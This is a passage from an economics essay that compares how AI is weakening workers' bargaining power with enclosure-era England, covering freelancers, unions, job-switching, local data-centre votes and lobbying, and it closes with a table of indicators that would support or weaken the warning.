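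The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call-centre work, has so far avoided the decline. Its outsourcing industry, which also does other office and computing work, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In Fortune (2026), the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. Filipino workers may therefore gain from the same technology that weakens the position of American workers. In England, northern labourers similarly gained from the mills while southern ones lost winter work to threshing machines.

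For freelancers, the change has come mainly because their clients can do more without them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

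Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and trying an AI first costs the client $80, mostly for time spent checking the result. If the AI succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, the attempt saves an average of $15 in fees, which is less than it costs, but at 41.3 per cent it saves about $248. The attempt becomes worthwhile once the success rate passes about 13 per cent, and the client then has an alternative to the freelancer, even if the freelancer has not yet lowered the price.

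Enclosure weakened labourers by shrinking their fallback, whereas here AI gives the client a better alternative. That can lower the worker's pay even if the worker's fallback stays the same, as happened when the farmer in the bargaining example found a replacement.

Freelancers may not get much warning before their incomes fall. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies of online labour markets and reports that they generally find lower demand or earnings in easily automated work such as writing and translation. Freelancers negotiate pay for each project, while an employee's salary usually stays the same until the next review. In enclosure-era England, men hired by the year were similarly protected from rising bread prices, while day labourers were not. Any delay between losing bargaining power and losing pay may therefore depend largely on the type of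 contract.

### Strikes, contracts and changing jobs

Some unions have won rules on AI, whereas one would expect workers to win less in negotiations if they were losing power before pay, even while wages held up. After American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, studios agreed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts and that no company could require a writer to use it. Video game performers went on strike in 2024 and reached an agreement in 2025 that requires consent for digital copies of their voices and likenesses. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike to stop companies from generating new material with the copies.

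These workers had a strong union and skills that employers still needed. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and even union members can be vulnerable to AI companies during a strike. Vipra describes how Meta recruited striking actors to help train software that recognises emotions. Their contracts barred commercial use of their likenesses but permanently gave away some broad rights. People without wages may accept terms like these because they need money, just as smallholders sold their plots to pay for fences.

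For most employees, the nearest modern equivalent of the cottager's cow is the extra pay they could get by changing jobs. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, reports ADP research showing that this premium is at its lowest since 2017 and staff turnover is at its lowest in nine years. Both are consistent with workers losing bargaining power, but the figures cover the whole American economy, and employers may be hiring less because government policy is uncertain. The premium would be much better evidence if ADP published separate figures for jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that are not.

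Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) finds that 38.5 per cent of people who switched jobs moved to a different category of job, up from 35 per cent in 2019. Some are moving into growing fields such as AI and data-centre work, while others may be leaving shrinking ones, so the rise could reflect either opportunity or necessity. Older workers in jobs exposed to AI have become more likely to leave since late 2022, according to a Boston College study described in InvestmentNews' *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (2026). Unlike workers in their early twenties, they can often live on a pension.

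Workers' expectations may already be affecting the terms they would accept. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income they would need to give up their jobs. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their work asked for less. Each standard deviation increase in how threatened they felt was associated with a reduction of 2 to 4 percentage points of salary in the income they asked for. Gloomier people may both fear AI more and ask for less, so this does not show that fear lowered their demands. A fifth of workers said they would not leave even for 120 per cent of their salary, which suggests that for many people a basic income would not replace everything a job provides.

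### Local votes and company influence

American voters have blocked some of what AI companies want to build. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They sided against data centres in nearly every one, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

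These votes gave people much more power than most commoners had. Each vote counted equally, whereas Parliament measured consent to an enclosure by the value of property. AI companies also need land and electricity, so towns control something that the companies cannot copy. But a company can build in the next county, and a town that refuses a data centre cannot stop local employers from using AI that runs elsewhere. So the votes are better evidence that people can protect their surroundings than that they can protect their jobs.

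Companies have more influence over national policy, though they do not always get their way. Several large AI companies wanted Washington to override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing such laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, also pledged more than $100 million to a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Companies can thus keep pursuing a policy after elected representatives have rejected it, which most local campaigners cannot afford to do.

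Some voters already feel they have lost influence. Jacobs finds that people who expect AI to harm jobs in their industry are more likely to call the political system "rigged", especially if they value their work for more than the pay. Such feelings could lead people to organise or to give up on voting, but they do not prove that people have lost influence.

### Readings that would support or weaken the warning

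The table matches each link in the chain with a measure from the enclosure period and one from today. The last column lists results that would count against the warning. Researchers can already follow hiring through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks employment by age and exposure to AI.

| Link | Enclosure-era measure | Today's measure | What it shows now | Reading that would count against the warning |
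|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resource gains value | Rents on charity land rose by about a quarter after enclosure | Remote Labor Index: 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 | Computing power can do far more paid work than a year ago | Scores stop rising, or clients keep hiring people for projects that AI can do |
| Property rules change | Claims allowed at Sedgmoor: 1,798 of 4,063 | Court rulings, licences and payments for training data | Some owners of registered rights get paid; most contributors do not | Laws or courts require consent or payment for all contributors |
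| The fallback goes | Yearly profit from a cow: about 14% of a man's income | Hiring of the young in exposed jobs; extra pay from changing jobs | Fewer openings for the young; a low premium for switching, with AI's part unclear | Both recover in exposed jobs while employers use more AI |
| Consent matters less | Share of owners who consented, by value of property | Local votes on data centres; AI terms in union contracts | Voters and strong unions can still win | Local bans hold, and workers in weaker unions win similar terms |
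| Incomes suffer later | Day labourers' real pay rose 14% from the 1750s to the 1840s; output per head rose 51% | Real pay in exposed jobs; labour's share of income | Slightly slower pay growth for exposed staff who stay; a labour share that was falling before ChatGPT | Pay in exposed jobs keeps pace for years after hiring slows |
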